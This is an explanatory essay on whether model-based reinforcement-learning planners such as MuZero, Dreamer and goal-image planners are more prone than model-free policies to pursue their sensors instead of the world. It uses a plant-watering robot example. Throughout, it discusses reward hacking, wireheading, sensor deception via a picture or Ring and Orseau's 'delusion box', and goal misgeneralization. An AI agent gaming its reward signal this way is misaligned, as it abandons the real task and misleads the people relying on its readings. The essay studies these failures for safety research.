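# Model-based planners with learned reward predictors: do they pursue their sensors more than model-free policies do?

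## What does it mean for an agent to pursue its sensors rather than the world?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error how to act, guided by a number that scores how well it is doing. Some of these programs also learn a model of their surroundings and use it to predict the results of different actions. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and Atari video games, searches through simulated futures before each move. Dreamer, a series of agents from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains on simulated futures and then acts without searching. Both depend on learned predictions of the score to tell good simulated futures from bad ones.

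A planner that picks futures by their predicted reward may aim for whatever produces high sensor readings, whether or not the thing the sensors measure has happened. Model-free policies could have the same fault. It is hard to tell whether planners have it more, partly because the field's usual notation doesn't distinguish the sensors from the world.

### Agents, observations and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey, starts with an agent that acts in steps. At each step, the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent's sensors deliver an observation, such as a camera image. The world state is how things are in the environment, whether or not the sensors show it. A single image rarely holds everything the agent needs, so the agent keeps an internal summary of its observations, called the latent state, and uses it to choose its next action.

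Murphy uses separate letters for the observation, the world state and the internal state. He then notes that researchers often assume every observation reveals the whole world state, which lets them use one letter for all three. This assumption is reasonable for chess, but for a robot with a camera it removes the gap between the observation and the world state, because it leaves no room for sensor error.

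During training the agent also receives a reward signal, one number per step. What training tries to make large is the sum of these numbers over time, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent slightly prefers the quicker route. With γ at 0.95 and steps a tenth of a second long, the agent effectively looks about two seconds ahead. The discount factor matters for any trick that takes effort now and brings reward for a long time afterwards. The value function gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from a given state onward, which in practice a neural network estimates.

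A model-free policy maps observations to actions, and training adjusts it using the rewards it actually receives, with no explicit model of the environment. A model-based agent also learns what tends to happen after each action and what reward tends to follow. Its reward predictor is the learned function that estimates the reward for an imagined step. The agent can search over imagined futures when choosing an action (decision-time planning, as in MuZero) or use them to train a policy (background planning, as in Dreamer). Murphy argues for learning a model because model-free methods may need a great many interactions with the environment, which are expensive in the real world.

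### The channel between the world and the number

Something physical has to carry the reward from the world into the agent. The common practice of treating the reward signal as the agent's goal leaves out this step. Murphy, for example, describes the goal as choosing a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, and he cites the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a received number. This is a fine description of what a designer asks of the training process, but an incomplete one of what the trained agent pursues.

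Suppose an engineer wants a robot to keep a room of potted plants watered. She has no sensors in the soil, so she writes a program that gives the robot reward whenever its camera image shows wet plants. The robot can get reward by watering the plants or by hanging a picture of wet plants in front of its camera. If it hangs the picture, it will keep getting reward even if the plants die.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a similar case, in which an office-cleaning robot earns reward for not seeing any messes and so closes its eyes. They attribute such cases to general causes rather than to careless designers. One is that a task usually concerns the state of the world, but the agent can confirm that state only through imperfect perception. Another is that even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, has to be computed somewhere,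 by a sensor or a set of transistors, and a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with it there. The plant robot needs only the imperfect perception and never has to tamper with the engineer's program. Researchers have built small versions of this problem, including the Camera Dropbox grid in *MONA* (2025), where an agent can push a block in front of a camera to collect the same reward more than once.

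Murphy calls the underlying condition perceptual aliasing. A camera image of a door may come from any of several places, and each may require a different action. A robot that puts a picture in front of its own lens creates this aliasing itself.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the channel a precise form. Every world state s has a true reward, which reflects what the designers wanted. Between the true reward and the agent sits a corruption function, which may differ from state to state:

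observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

In most states C_s leaves the reward unchanged, but in a few it returns the maximum reward regardless of its input. Their example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. Everitt and Hutter had used nearly the same formula a year earlier in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which explicitly includes the distorting function in the world state. Modifying the reward sensor is therefore a change to the world like any other.

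Everitt and colleagues then prove that observed rewards alone cannot show the agent which states are corrupt. For any true reward function with values between 0 and 1, and any corruption function, they can construct a second world where the true reward is one minus the original and the corruption function undoes that flip before applying the original corruption. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, but whatever earns the most true reward in one earns the least in the other. If nothing limits what the corruption may look like, every policy therefore has a worst-case regret (its shortfall in true reward against the best policy) at least half as large as that of the worst policy. The plant robot's observed rewards would be the same whether watering is the real job and the picture is a trick, or the reverse.

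This theorem is perhaps less worrying than it first seems. It allows every conceivable corruption, and Everitt and colleagues themselves call the result unsurprising on those terms. The robot also has more information than the numbers alone, since its camera recorded the picture approaching. Amodei and colleagues point out that, in principle, some reward function of actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but it is often too complicated to use. A robot that remembers lifting a picture to its lens has the information it needs to discount what it sees next, but whether it does so depends on what training has made it aim at.

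Deceiving a sensor is also different from exploiting a badly chosen reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and many later papers call both reward hacking. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes exploiting a reward that correctly measures the wrong thing from interfering with the measurement, a narrower failure known as wireheading. If a robot drowns the plants because the engineer never specified how much water is enough, it has exploited a poor specification while its camera works correctly. A better specification would fix that problem, but it would do little to stop the robot from putting a picture in front of its lens, as long as it can still reach the lens.

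### A test by forced choice

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) offers a definition based on what an agent chooses. The agent must choose between doing the task without getting the reward and getting the reward without doing the task. If it reliably takes the reward, Turner calls it a reward optimizer, whether or not its network explicitly represents reward.

The plant robot could be offered either a room of wet plants with the camera's link to the reward program cut, or a room of dry plants with the picture over the lens and the rewards arriving. If it reliably chooses the picture, it has a sensor-directed goal, meaning one that is met when the sensors or the reward signal read a certain way, whatever the state of the world. This definition is a little broader than Turner's because it also covers an agent that aims for a particular camera image and never receives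 a reward.

The choice has to be reliable, because one odd choice may be an accident of exploration. The agent also has to be able to tell what each option leads to. If a robot walks past the picture because nothing in its experience connects pictures with reward, that doesn't show that it cares about plants. The test also can't identify motive, because a model would take the signal whether it treated reward as an end in itself or pursued a grader's approval to protect some other objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) draws this distinction for models that adapt to whatever they believe a grader rewards.

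An agent may also learn to pursue something other than its sensors or its task. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained model-free agents on CoinRun, a video game in which touching a coin gives the only reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging obstacles competently. The experiment cannot separate sensors from world, because the coin is both the task and the source of the reward, but it shows that training on a reward can produce an agent that pursues neither the reward nor the task. A plant robot might similarly learn to go wherever the watering can is.

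In another experiment, which came closer to a forced choice, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. Nobody could have predicted this from the training runs, because the target in them was always both yellow and a line.

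The plant robot's ordinary behaviour has the same limitation. As long as nobody hangs a picture, wet plants, an image of wet plants and a reward all occur together, so any pressure towards one is equally pressure towards the others, as Turner's essay also notes. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as the set of reward functions that fit everything the trained agent does in its training states. "Keep the plants wet" and "keep the image showing wet plants" both belong to this set, and more training of the same kind will not remove either.

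A situation in which the two goals call for different actions can remove one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such situations distinguishing. In two of its three test environments, agents from every training method scored high on non-distinguishing levels, whatever mix of levels they had trained on. These included agents that pursued the wrong goal on distinguishing levels, so high scores on non-distinguishing levels reveal little about which goal an agent pursues. Even a small amount of distinguishing experience can have a large effect, though. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents pursued it much more often at test time.

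In practice, agents do sometimes pursue the signal rather than the world. Che and Wu (2026) report in *Greed Is Learned* that reinforcement learning can make a policy pursue a displayed payoff, such as a balance or a score, at the expense of the true task, and that this behaviour carries over to domains outside its training. This result alone does not show whether planning makes a sensor-directed goal more likely.

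### Two failures that share a name

The literature uses "delusion" in two senses. In the sense used so far, a delusion is a reachable situation in which the sensors indicate success that the world state does not contain, and delusion-seeking means choosing it over real success when both are available. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) applies "delusional" to plans that aim at a hallucinated future, meaning one that cannot happen. The learned models in that paper sometimes generate states that do not exist in the environment, and sometimes states that exist but that the agent can no longer reach. In one of the test games, an agent that has picked up a sword can never again be without it, yet a planner may still aim for a state in which it has none. The plant robot would make this kind of error if its model predicted that an empty can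 refills itself on the way to the next pot, and the next camera image of dry soil would contradict that prediction. The robot with the picture correctly predicts a steady view of wet plants and a steady reward. Better prediction therefore prevents plans that aim at hallucinated futures, but it may make delusions in the first sense easier to find. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) draws a related distinction in its definitions between model exploitation, where the error is in the model of what follows from an action, and reward hacking, where it is in the reward function.

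### What the comparison has to settle

Whether planners pursue their sensors more than model-free policies do depends partly on how the planner scores imagined futures. If it scores them by how closely the imagined camera image matches a picture of wet plants, its builders have given it a sensor-directed goal. It is less clear that a planner has such a goal if it scores futures by predicted reward or value.

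The plant robot's reward predictor may respond to either the plants or the image, because the two always agreed in the episodes it learned from. Only a case where they disagree, such as the picture, would show which. Langosco and colleagues found that within a single agent trained on CoinRun, the component that chose actions and the component that estimated value had learned different proxies for the coin. An agent that searches using its value estimates might therefore go somewhere its policy would not.

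The search also has to affect what the agent does. MuZero's search starts from a policy prior, a learned policy that determines which actions the search tries first. If the prior gives almost no weight to fetching the picture, the search may never try it. Dreamer does not search when it acts, so its predicted scores can affect its behaviour only through training.

A model-free policy learns from the same reward signal, through the same camera, so if it ever happens to hang up the picture, the rewards will reinforce that too. A planner that hangs up the picture is therefore evidence against planning only if a model-free policy with the same sensors and experience would have kept watering the plants.

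## What do MuZero, Dreamer and goal-image planners score when they imagine a future?

A planner can predict something without scoring it. The plant robot's model might predict the next camera image, the next reward or both, and its builders could rank imagined futures by either. MuZero predicts rewards but not images. Dreamer predicts both during training but scores imagined futures only by their predicted rewards. Goal-image planners, a type of robot controller, predict future images or numerical encodings of them, and give higher scores to futures that look like a picture of the desired result.

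### How MuZero searches

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero. AlphaZero played Go, chess and shogi by searching through future moves, using a simulator of the rules to compute the position each move would lead to. MuZero has to learn a replacement for that simulator.

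MuZero's learned model has three functions. The representation function turns past observations into a latent state. In Atari games, its input is the last 32 screen images and the 32 actions that led to them.

z⁰ = representation(o₁, …, oₜ)

The dynamics function takes a latent state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state.

rᵏ, zᵏ = dynamics(zᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

The prediction function takes a latent state and returns an estimate of the state's value and a probability for each action. These probabilities serve as the policy prior.

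pᵏ, vᵏ = prediction(zᵏ)

The superscript k counts imagined steps. The model receives real observations only at step 0, then runs on its own latent states. If the plant robot worked this way, it would imagine "pick up the watering can, then walk to the fern" by applying the dynamics function twice. This would produce two predicted rewards, a latent state and a value, but no imagined view of the fern.

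To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of real experience and feeds the dynamics function the actions that the agent actually took, for five imagined steps. At each step it compares three predictions with their targets:

loss = Σₖ [ reward error(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + value error(yₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + policy error(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here u is the reward the agent received, π is the distribution over actions that the search produced at that point, and the last term discourages large network weights. The value target y is the final result in board games. In Atari it adds up n real rewards and uses the search's own value estimate, V, for everything after them:

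yₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿVₜ₊ₙ

No term in the loss concerns images. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the latent state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation, or match the true state of the environment. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021) add in *Self-Consistent Models and Values* that an imagined latent state need not match the one the representation function would produce from the real observations at that later step. The robot's imagined "fern watered" state and its real one could therefore consist of quite different numbers, as long as both led to the right rewards, values and action probabilities.

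When it is time to act, MuZero runs a series of simulations, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each starts from the current latent state and follows a path through the tree of actions that earlier simulations have tried. At each point it selects the action with the highest

Q(a) + P(a) · c · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average score of the simulations that have taken action a so far, and P(a) is the policy prior. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a from this point, and N is the total for all actions. c grows with N, but slowly enough to stay close to 1.25 in searches of this size. Since Atari scores have no natural upper limit, MuZero rescales Q to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far.

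When a simulation reaches an action that the search has not tried, the model computes the new latent state with its reward, value and action probabilities, and adds it to the tree. A path of l steps then receives the score

G = r¹ + γr² + … + γˡ⁻¹rˡ + γˡvˡ

and the search updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, MuZero picks a real action at random, favouring those with the most visits. Everything in G is a predicted reward except the last term, which is a predicted value.

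The prior has a large effect on which futures receive a score at all. Suppose the plant robot can either water the plants or fetch the picture, and watering has a steady rescaled score of 0.5. An untried action starts with a Q of 0. If the prior gives the picture a probability of 10%, the formula first selects it after about 30 simulations, which is within the budget of an Atari search. If the prior gives it 1%, the formula first selects it after about 1,600 simulations, and the robot will have acted long before that. Once the search has tried the picture and found a high predicted score, Q rises and the prior matters less. (While training on board games, MuZero also adds random noise to the search, which gives unlikely moves more of a chance.)

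AlphaZero's simulator ruled out illegal moves everywhere in the search tree, but MuZero rules them out only for the first move. Deeper in the tree, only a low prior makes the search less likely to explore an illegal move. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network quickly learns to assign low probabilities to such moves, because they never occur in the games it trains on.

This is decision-time planning, but the search also affects training, because its visit counts become the policy targets and its value estimates are used in the value targets. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) divides model-based methods into those that use the model to improve acting and those that use it to improve learning, and notes that one agent can do both. If MuZero's search keeps returning to the picture, training will make the policy prior favor it earlier in later searches.

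### Value equivalence

MuZero's model is an example of a value-equivalent model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the idea using the Bellman update, a one-step lookahead that reinforcement learning uses to improve its value estimates. Given a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the update computes

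Tv(s) = expected value of [ r(s, a) + γv(s′) ]

where a is the action that π chooses in state s and s′ is the state that follows. A learned model is value equivalent to the environment, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if it gives the same Tv as the environment for every policy and every function in those sets.

This requirement can be much weaker than predicting what happens next. Suppose that watering the fern always leads to a state worth 4, but a model predicts an even chance of a state worth 2 and a state worth 6. The expected value is 4 either way, so if the model also gets the reward right, it meets the requirement for this v, even though neither predicted outcome can occur. Adding a function to the set that values the three states differently would usually expose the error. Farquhar and colleagues use the same logic to train a value-equivalent model in a small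 test environment. They penalise the squared difference between the expected next value under the model and the value of the state that actually followed.

Grimm and colleagues argue that this looseness is useful. An agent has limited capacity, and a model that has to predict every observation uses some of it on details that don't affect any decision. They present value equivalence as the principle behind MuZero and several earlier agents.

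A later version, from *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), uses long-run values instead of a one-step update, so it needs no set of functions. As He and colleagues explain it, the model must give the true long-run value of every policy in a set, and if the set contains all deterministic policies, planning with the model is guaranteed to find an optimal policy. The 2021 paper also showed that a simplified form of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error by this standard, so reducing that loss limits the error. This result concerns the training objective, but He and colleagues also measured the models MuZero learns and found them less accurate for policies unlike those that had gathered the data.

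Whether a value-equivalent model needs to represent the plant robot's plants depends on the set of policies. While the picture hangs in front of the camera, the robot gets the same reward whether the plants are alive or dead. If every policy in the set leaves the picture in place, the model doesn't need to represent the plants at all. If one policy eventually takes the picture down, the model does need to represent them, because dead plants will then earn nothing. In general, a value-equivalent model can omit any part of the world state that never affects the reward signal under the policies in question. This omission doesn't give the robot a reason to hang the picture, but it may leave the model with no information that would let a search prefer living plants behind it.

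### How Dreamer trains in imagination

Dreamer's model has to account for images too. The third version, DreamerV3, appeared in *Nature* as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025). It has a world model, an actor that serves as its policy, and a critic that serves as its value function. The world model consists of six learned parts, in which ~ means a random draw from a predicted distribution:

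- Sequence model: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Encoder: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)
- Dynamics predictor: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- Reward predictor: r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Continue predictor: ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Decoder: ôₜ ~ p(ôₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The latent state consists of a vector h, which carries the agent's memory of earlier steps, and z, which summarises the current observation. The encoder computes z from the camera image, while the dynamics predictor predicts it from h alone. If that prediction is accurate enough, the model can keep running without images. The continue predictor estimates whether the episode goes on.

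The decoder and the reward and continue predictors share a prediction loss:

L_pred = −log p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − log p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − log p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The first term penalises the latent state when the decoder can't rebuild the observation from it. Another loss, with weight 1, trains the dynamics predictor to match the encoder, and a further one, with weight 0.1, trains the encoder to produce latent states that are easy to predict. A latent state that carried no information would be the easiest to predict, so Dreamer ignores these two losses once they fall below a small threshold.

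Unlike MuZero, Dreamer learns to predict observations. *MuDreamer* (2024), which removes pixel reconstruction, explains that the reconstruction loss forces all the information about an observation to pass through the model's hidden state. In an earlier version of the DreamerV3 paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested Dreamer on 14 tasks while stopping either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mainly on reconstruction, which MuZero does not use to learn its latent state.

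However, Dreamer doesn't use the decoder when it trains its actor. Training starts from latent states that the encoder computes from past experience. The actor chooses an action, the sequence model and dynamics predictor supply the next latent state, and the reward predictor assigns it a reward. This repeats for up to 16 steps. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) likewise describes DreamerV3 as optimising its policy on latent trajectories rather than pixel observations. Researchers can run the decoder on an imagined trajectory to watch it as a video.

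Dreamer scores the imagined sequence with a quantity called the λ-return, which it computes backwards from the last step:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁], with R_T = v_T

The reward predictor supplies every reward r in this formula, and the critic supplies every value v. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how they combine. When λ is 0, the formula adds the critic's estimate after one predicted reward, and when λ is 1, it sums the predicted rewards to the end of the sequence and adds the critic's estimate only there.

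Even with λ at 1, the critic can supply most of the score. Dreamer's discount factor is 0.997, so a reward of 1 per step forever has a total discounted value of about 333. The 16 imagined steps account for roughly 16 of that, and the critic must supply the other 95%. The picture in front of the lens would produce a steady reward like this, so whether the robot learned to fetch it would depend more on whether the critic had learned that the rewards continue than on the reward predictor's output at any one step.

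The actor then adjusts the probability of each imagined action in proportion to

(Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S)

where S measures the spread of returns, so that tasks with large scores don't produce oversized updates. An action that led to a higher return than the critic expected becomes more likely, and one that led to a lower return becomes less likely. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring. The critic trains mostly on the same imagined sequences, but it also trains, at a lower weight, on real sequences with the rewards the agent received. This gives it some direct contact with the environment.

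Hafner and colleagues report that the reward predictor and critic, which started with random weights, could predict large rewards early in training and delay learning. This small problem shows how directly this training depends on predicted reward. They fixed it by initializing the output weights of both networks to zero. Presumably the actor had been learning to pursue rewards that existed only in the untrained networks' predictions.

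In the real environment, Dreamer samples each action from the actor without looking ahead. If a Dreamer robot reaches for the picture, it does so because earlier training, mostly on imagined sequences, made that action more likely. Training on imagined sequences is a form of background planning, and it lets the actor learn from situations the agent has never been in. By contrast, Farquhar and colleagues note that MuZero's loss updates values only for latent states that correspond to real states, which the agent reached by taking the same actions in the environment. Imagined alternatives still influence MuZero's training, but only through the search results it uses as targets.

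### Dreamer 4 and a 2026 variant

Dreamer 4 scores imagined futures in the same way but never acts in the environment during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it to collect diamonds in Minecraft using only recordings of people playing. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. According to Murphy, the recordings totaled about 2,500 hours, and the rewards came from their accompanying metadata.

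Training has three phases. First, a tokenizer learns to compress and reconstruct video frames, and a dynamics model learns to predict the compressed frames that follow each action. Next, two small networks learn to predict the human players' actions and the rewards in the recordings. Finally, reinforcement learning on imagined sequences adjusts the policy and the value function, while the dynamics model stays fixed. The paper describes the aim of this last phase as maximising the learned reward model.

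DreamerV3 keeps acting in the real environment as it trains, so if it wrongly predicts that a trick will earn a reward, trying the trick there provides evidence of the mistake. Dreamer 4 gets no such evidence, so an error in its reward predictor can persist throughout imagination training.

Two features limit how far the policy can pursue such an error, though neither checks whether the predicted reward is correct. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the policy trained to imitate the human players. The policy update also uses only the sign of the difference between the return and the critic's estimate, so an imagined action with a very high predicted return changes the policy no more than one with a return slightly above the estimate.

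In Dreamer 4, the part of the network that predicts frames also has no access to the task instructions, although the part that receives those instructions has access to the predicted frames. The imagined future therefore depends on the agent's actions and not directly on its task. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap call this separation crucial for avoiding causal confusion. Without it, the model might learn that an instruction to find a diamond makes a diamond likely to appear, because the two often occur together in the recordings.

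ProbDreamer, a Dreamer variant from *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (Wong, 2026), adds a kind of search to Dreamer's imagination but not to its choice of real actions. It follows several possible latent states at once. The full version can also try several actions from each state and keep the branches with the highest scores. A branch's score is the critic's predicted value plus a bonus for disagreement among several copies of the dynamics model.

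Wong tested it on a simple game where the agent must escape three predators and a perfect score is 0. Standard Dreamer scored −9.21. A light version that followed two latent states without branching did slightly better, at −8.79, but a version with four-way branching scored −53.78. Wong suggests that an inaccurate critic gave high values to unrealistic futures and that the search then kept those futures for training. Branching can't be the whole explanation, since a version with eight latent states and no branching also did badly, at −26.84. Wong presents this small, single-game trial as a proof of concept.

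### Planners that aim at a goal image

Goal-image planners need no reward. Someone gives the robot a picture of the desired result, and the planner looks for actions that will make the camera's view match it.

An early form was visual foresight, which began with Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine's *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (2016). They trained a network to predict video and used it to plan how a robot should push objects, according to *Transporters with Visual Foresight for Solving Unseen Rearrangement Tasks* (2022). *Visual Foresight* (2018) continued this work. Predicting whole images takes a lot of computation, and the models can use much of their capacity on details that don't matter for the task.

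More recent systems predict an embedding of the image instead, meaning a list of numbers that a vision network computes from it. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, use an existing vision network, DINOv2, as the encoder and leave it unchanged. They train a second network to predict the next embedding from recent embeddings and actions, by minimising

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − enc(oₜ₊₁)‖²

where ẑ is the predicted embedding and enc(o) is the embedding of the image that the camera actually recorded. The training data contain no rewards. To plan, the system computes an embedding of the goal image o_g and searches for the actions that minimise the cost

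C = ‖ẑ_T − enc(o_g)‖²

where ẑ_T is the predicted embedding at the end of the plan. Apart from the choice of target image, this has the same form as the training loss.

DINO-WM searches for a plan with the cross-entropy method. It samples many action sequences, runs each through the model and keeps those with the lowest cost, then samples similar sequences and repeats. The controller can carry out the start of the best plan, take a new camera image and plan again, which is called model predictive control. An optional decoder can turn predicted embeddings into images for people to view, but planning doesn't use it.

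Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM on mazes, object pushing, a simulated robot arm, rope and loose particles, and report that it did better than earlier world models at reaching arbitrary goals on their hardest tasks. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied the same approach to physical robots. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of each video. They then trained a second model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how each action changes the embedding. This model planned towards goal images to pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories, with no reward and no training data from those laboratories. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes these methods as predicting the relevant parts of a future rather than reconstructing every detail.

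For the plant robot, the goal image would be a photograph of wet plants. The robot could reduce the cost by watering the plants or by holding a print of that photograph in front of its camera. A well-placed print might even reduce it more, because real leaves move and the light changes, so watered plants will rarely match the photograph exactly. By the definition in the previous section, the robot has a sensor-directed goal, because its cost depends only on the predicted image.

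Using an embedding doesn't change this, because the encoder computes it from the image. Two situations that produce the same image also produce the same embedding. If anything, an encoder that ignores fine detail makes the trick easier, because a slightly imperfect print can still match. A camera image from another angle or the planner's memory of what it did earlier could distinguish the two situations, but the cost above uses neither.

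This doesn't mean that DINO-WM or V-JEPA 2-AC would put a picture of the goal in front of the camera in practice. The planner would have to predict what happens when the robot lifts a print towards the lens, and the search would have to find that sequence of actions. V-JEPA 2-AC's robot training recordings probably contain few examples of similar actions. In the published tests, moving the object to the right place was the practical way to match the goal image, so good performance there doesn't show whether a more capable version would move the object or use a picture.

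A planner can also predict images without scoring them by how closely they match a goal image. *Transporters with Visual Foresight for Solving Unseen Rearrangement Tasks* mentions systems that predict the next image and then estimate its value. Such a system makes the same kind of prediction as visual foresight but scores it more like Dreamer does.

### Comparing the scores

| Design | What the model learns to predict | What it scores | When search happens |
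|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Rewards, values and action probabilities | Predicted rewards along a path, plus the predicted value at its end | Before each action; the results also become training targets |
| Dreamer (DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4) | Latent states, rewards and values; also images, through reconstruction | Predicted rewards and values, combined in the λ-return | None when acting; imagined futures train the policy beforehand |
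| Goal-image planners (DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC) | Embeddings of future images | Closeness of the predicted embedding to that of the goal image | During the task, with new plans as new images arrive |

Therefore, only goal-image planners literally target predicted observations, and the recent ones target an encoding of the observation rather than the image itself. MuZero and Dreamer target predicted reward and value, which could still lead them to pursue their sensors indirectly.

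## Why would an ideal planner choose to deceive its own sensors?

The picture of wet plants is a crude trick, and a real robot might never discover it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) removed both limits by imagining a device that can show an agent anything, and agents that plan almost perfectly. These agents never run out of time to search, so what they do with the device depends on what they maximise.

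### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau call the device a delusion box. It sits between the environment and the agent's sensors. At each step the environment produces an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ)

where d is a function from observations to observations. The agent writes d itself, because every action has two parts: a program for the box and an ordinary action such as moving an arm. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged. A plant robot with this box wouldn't need a picture. It could replace its camera image with any other image, and its reward with any other reward, whenever it liked.

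The agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones and takes the action with the best expected result. No computer could run it, but Ring and Orseau use it because only an incomputable agent can be sure of finding the best strategy, which makes it useful for studying the limits of agents that computers can run.

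Each agent chooses the action a with the highest value v(ha), where

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent gives to observing o next. The utility function u assigns a number to a history, and w weights that number by how far in the future it falls. The environments the agent considers have world states, but these are not inputs to u. Ring and Orseau's four agents differ only in u and w.

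### Four agents and their choices

The reward-maximising agent's utility is the latest reward, which lies between 0 and 1 and arrives as part of the observation. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose that P is the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ is the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is then worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most

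P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1

so the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If honest work earns an average of 0.5, the agent has to be about 67% sure that the box exists, and if it earns 0.9, about 91% sure. These figures are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that in a world with no box the agent would earn the maximum by working and nothing by trying the trick.

This agent can change only the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact, so the plant robot could receive full reward while still seeing that its plants are dying. Ring and Orseau compare this behaviour to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and learn about the world.

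The goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 the first time it reaches its goal, and that utility halves with every step it takes to get there. Its goal is a condition on its observations, like the target photograph of the goal-image planners. If the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal has length m, and meeting it honestly takes n actions, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2^(m − n). For example, if watering the plants takes ten steps but a single image of wet plants meets the goal, the agent will use the box if it gives the box a probability of more than 1 in 512. The box offers no advantage when meeting the goal honestly takes only m actions.

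The prediction-seeking agent earns utility by correctly predicting its next observation. An ideal predictor makes roughly −log₂(p) mistakes before it settles on an environment it initially gave probability p, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities. If all environments with a delusion box had a combined probability of 1/8, and the true one had probability 1/1024, the agent would need about three mistakes to become convinced it had a box and about ten to learn how its own environment worked. It therefore finds the box first and programs it to show something predictable. This argument doesn't apply directly to Dreamer, which trains its model to predict well but doesn't choose actions that make prediction easier.

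The knowledge-seeking agent has nearly the opposite utility:

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all the environments that could have produced its history. The agent scores well when its observations rule out many environments. It already knows what its own program will make the box show, so those observations can't help it tell one environment with a box from another. With the numbers above, the box can bring ρ(h) down to 1/8 at best, while observing the real environment can bring it down towards 1/1024. The agent therefore has a reason to leave the box alone.

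Ring and Orseau claim only that the knowledge-seeking agent will not *consistently* use the box. Trying the box might teach the agent something about how it works, but using it all the time would cut off better sources of information. Their argument assumes the agent already knows its true environment, and they only expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box's programs cannot produce random observations. A box that could show random static might suit a knowledge-seeking agent as well as the real world does.

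Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. But such an agent would have no reason to water someone's plants unless doing so was informative, and Hibbard objects that its very specialised utility still leaves it open to other harmful behaviour.

### What the argument assumes

Hibbard remarks in an earlier paper that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau themselves label most of their results "statements" and "arguments". Their argument about the reward-maximising agent is close to a proof once P is high enough. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent is looser, because it depends on a learning agent behaving like one with nothing left to learn.

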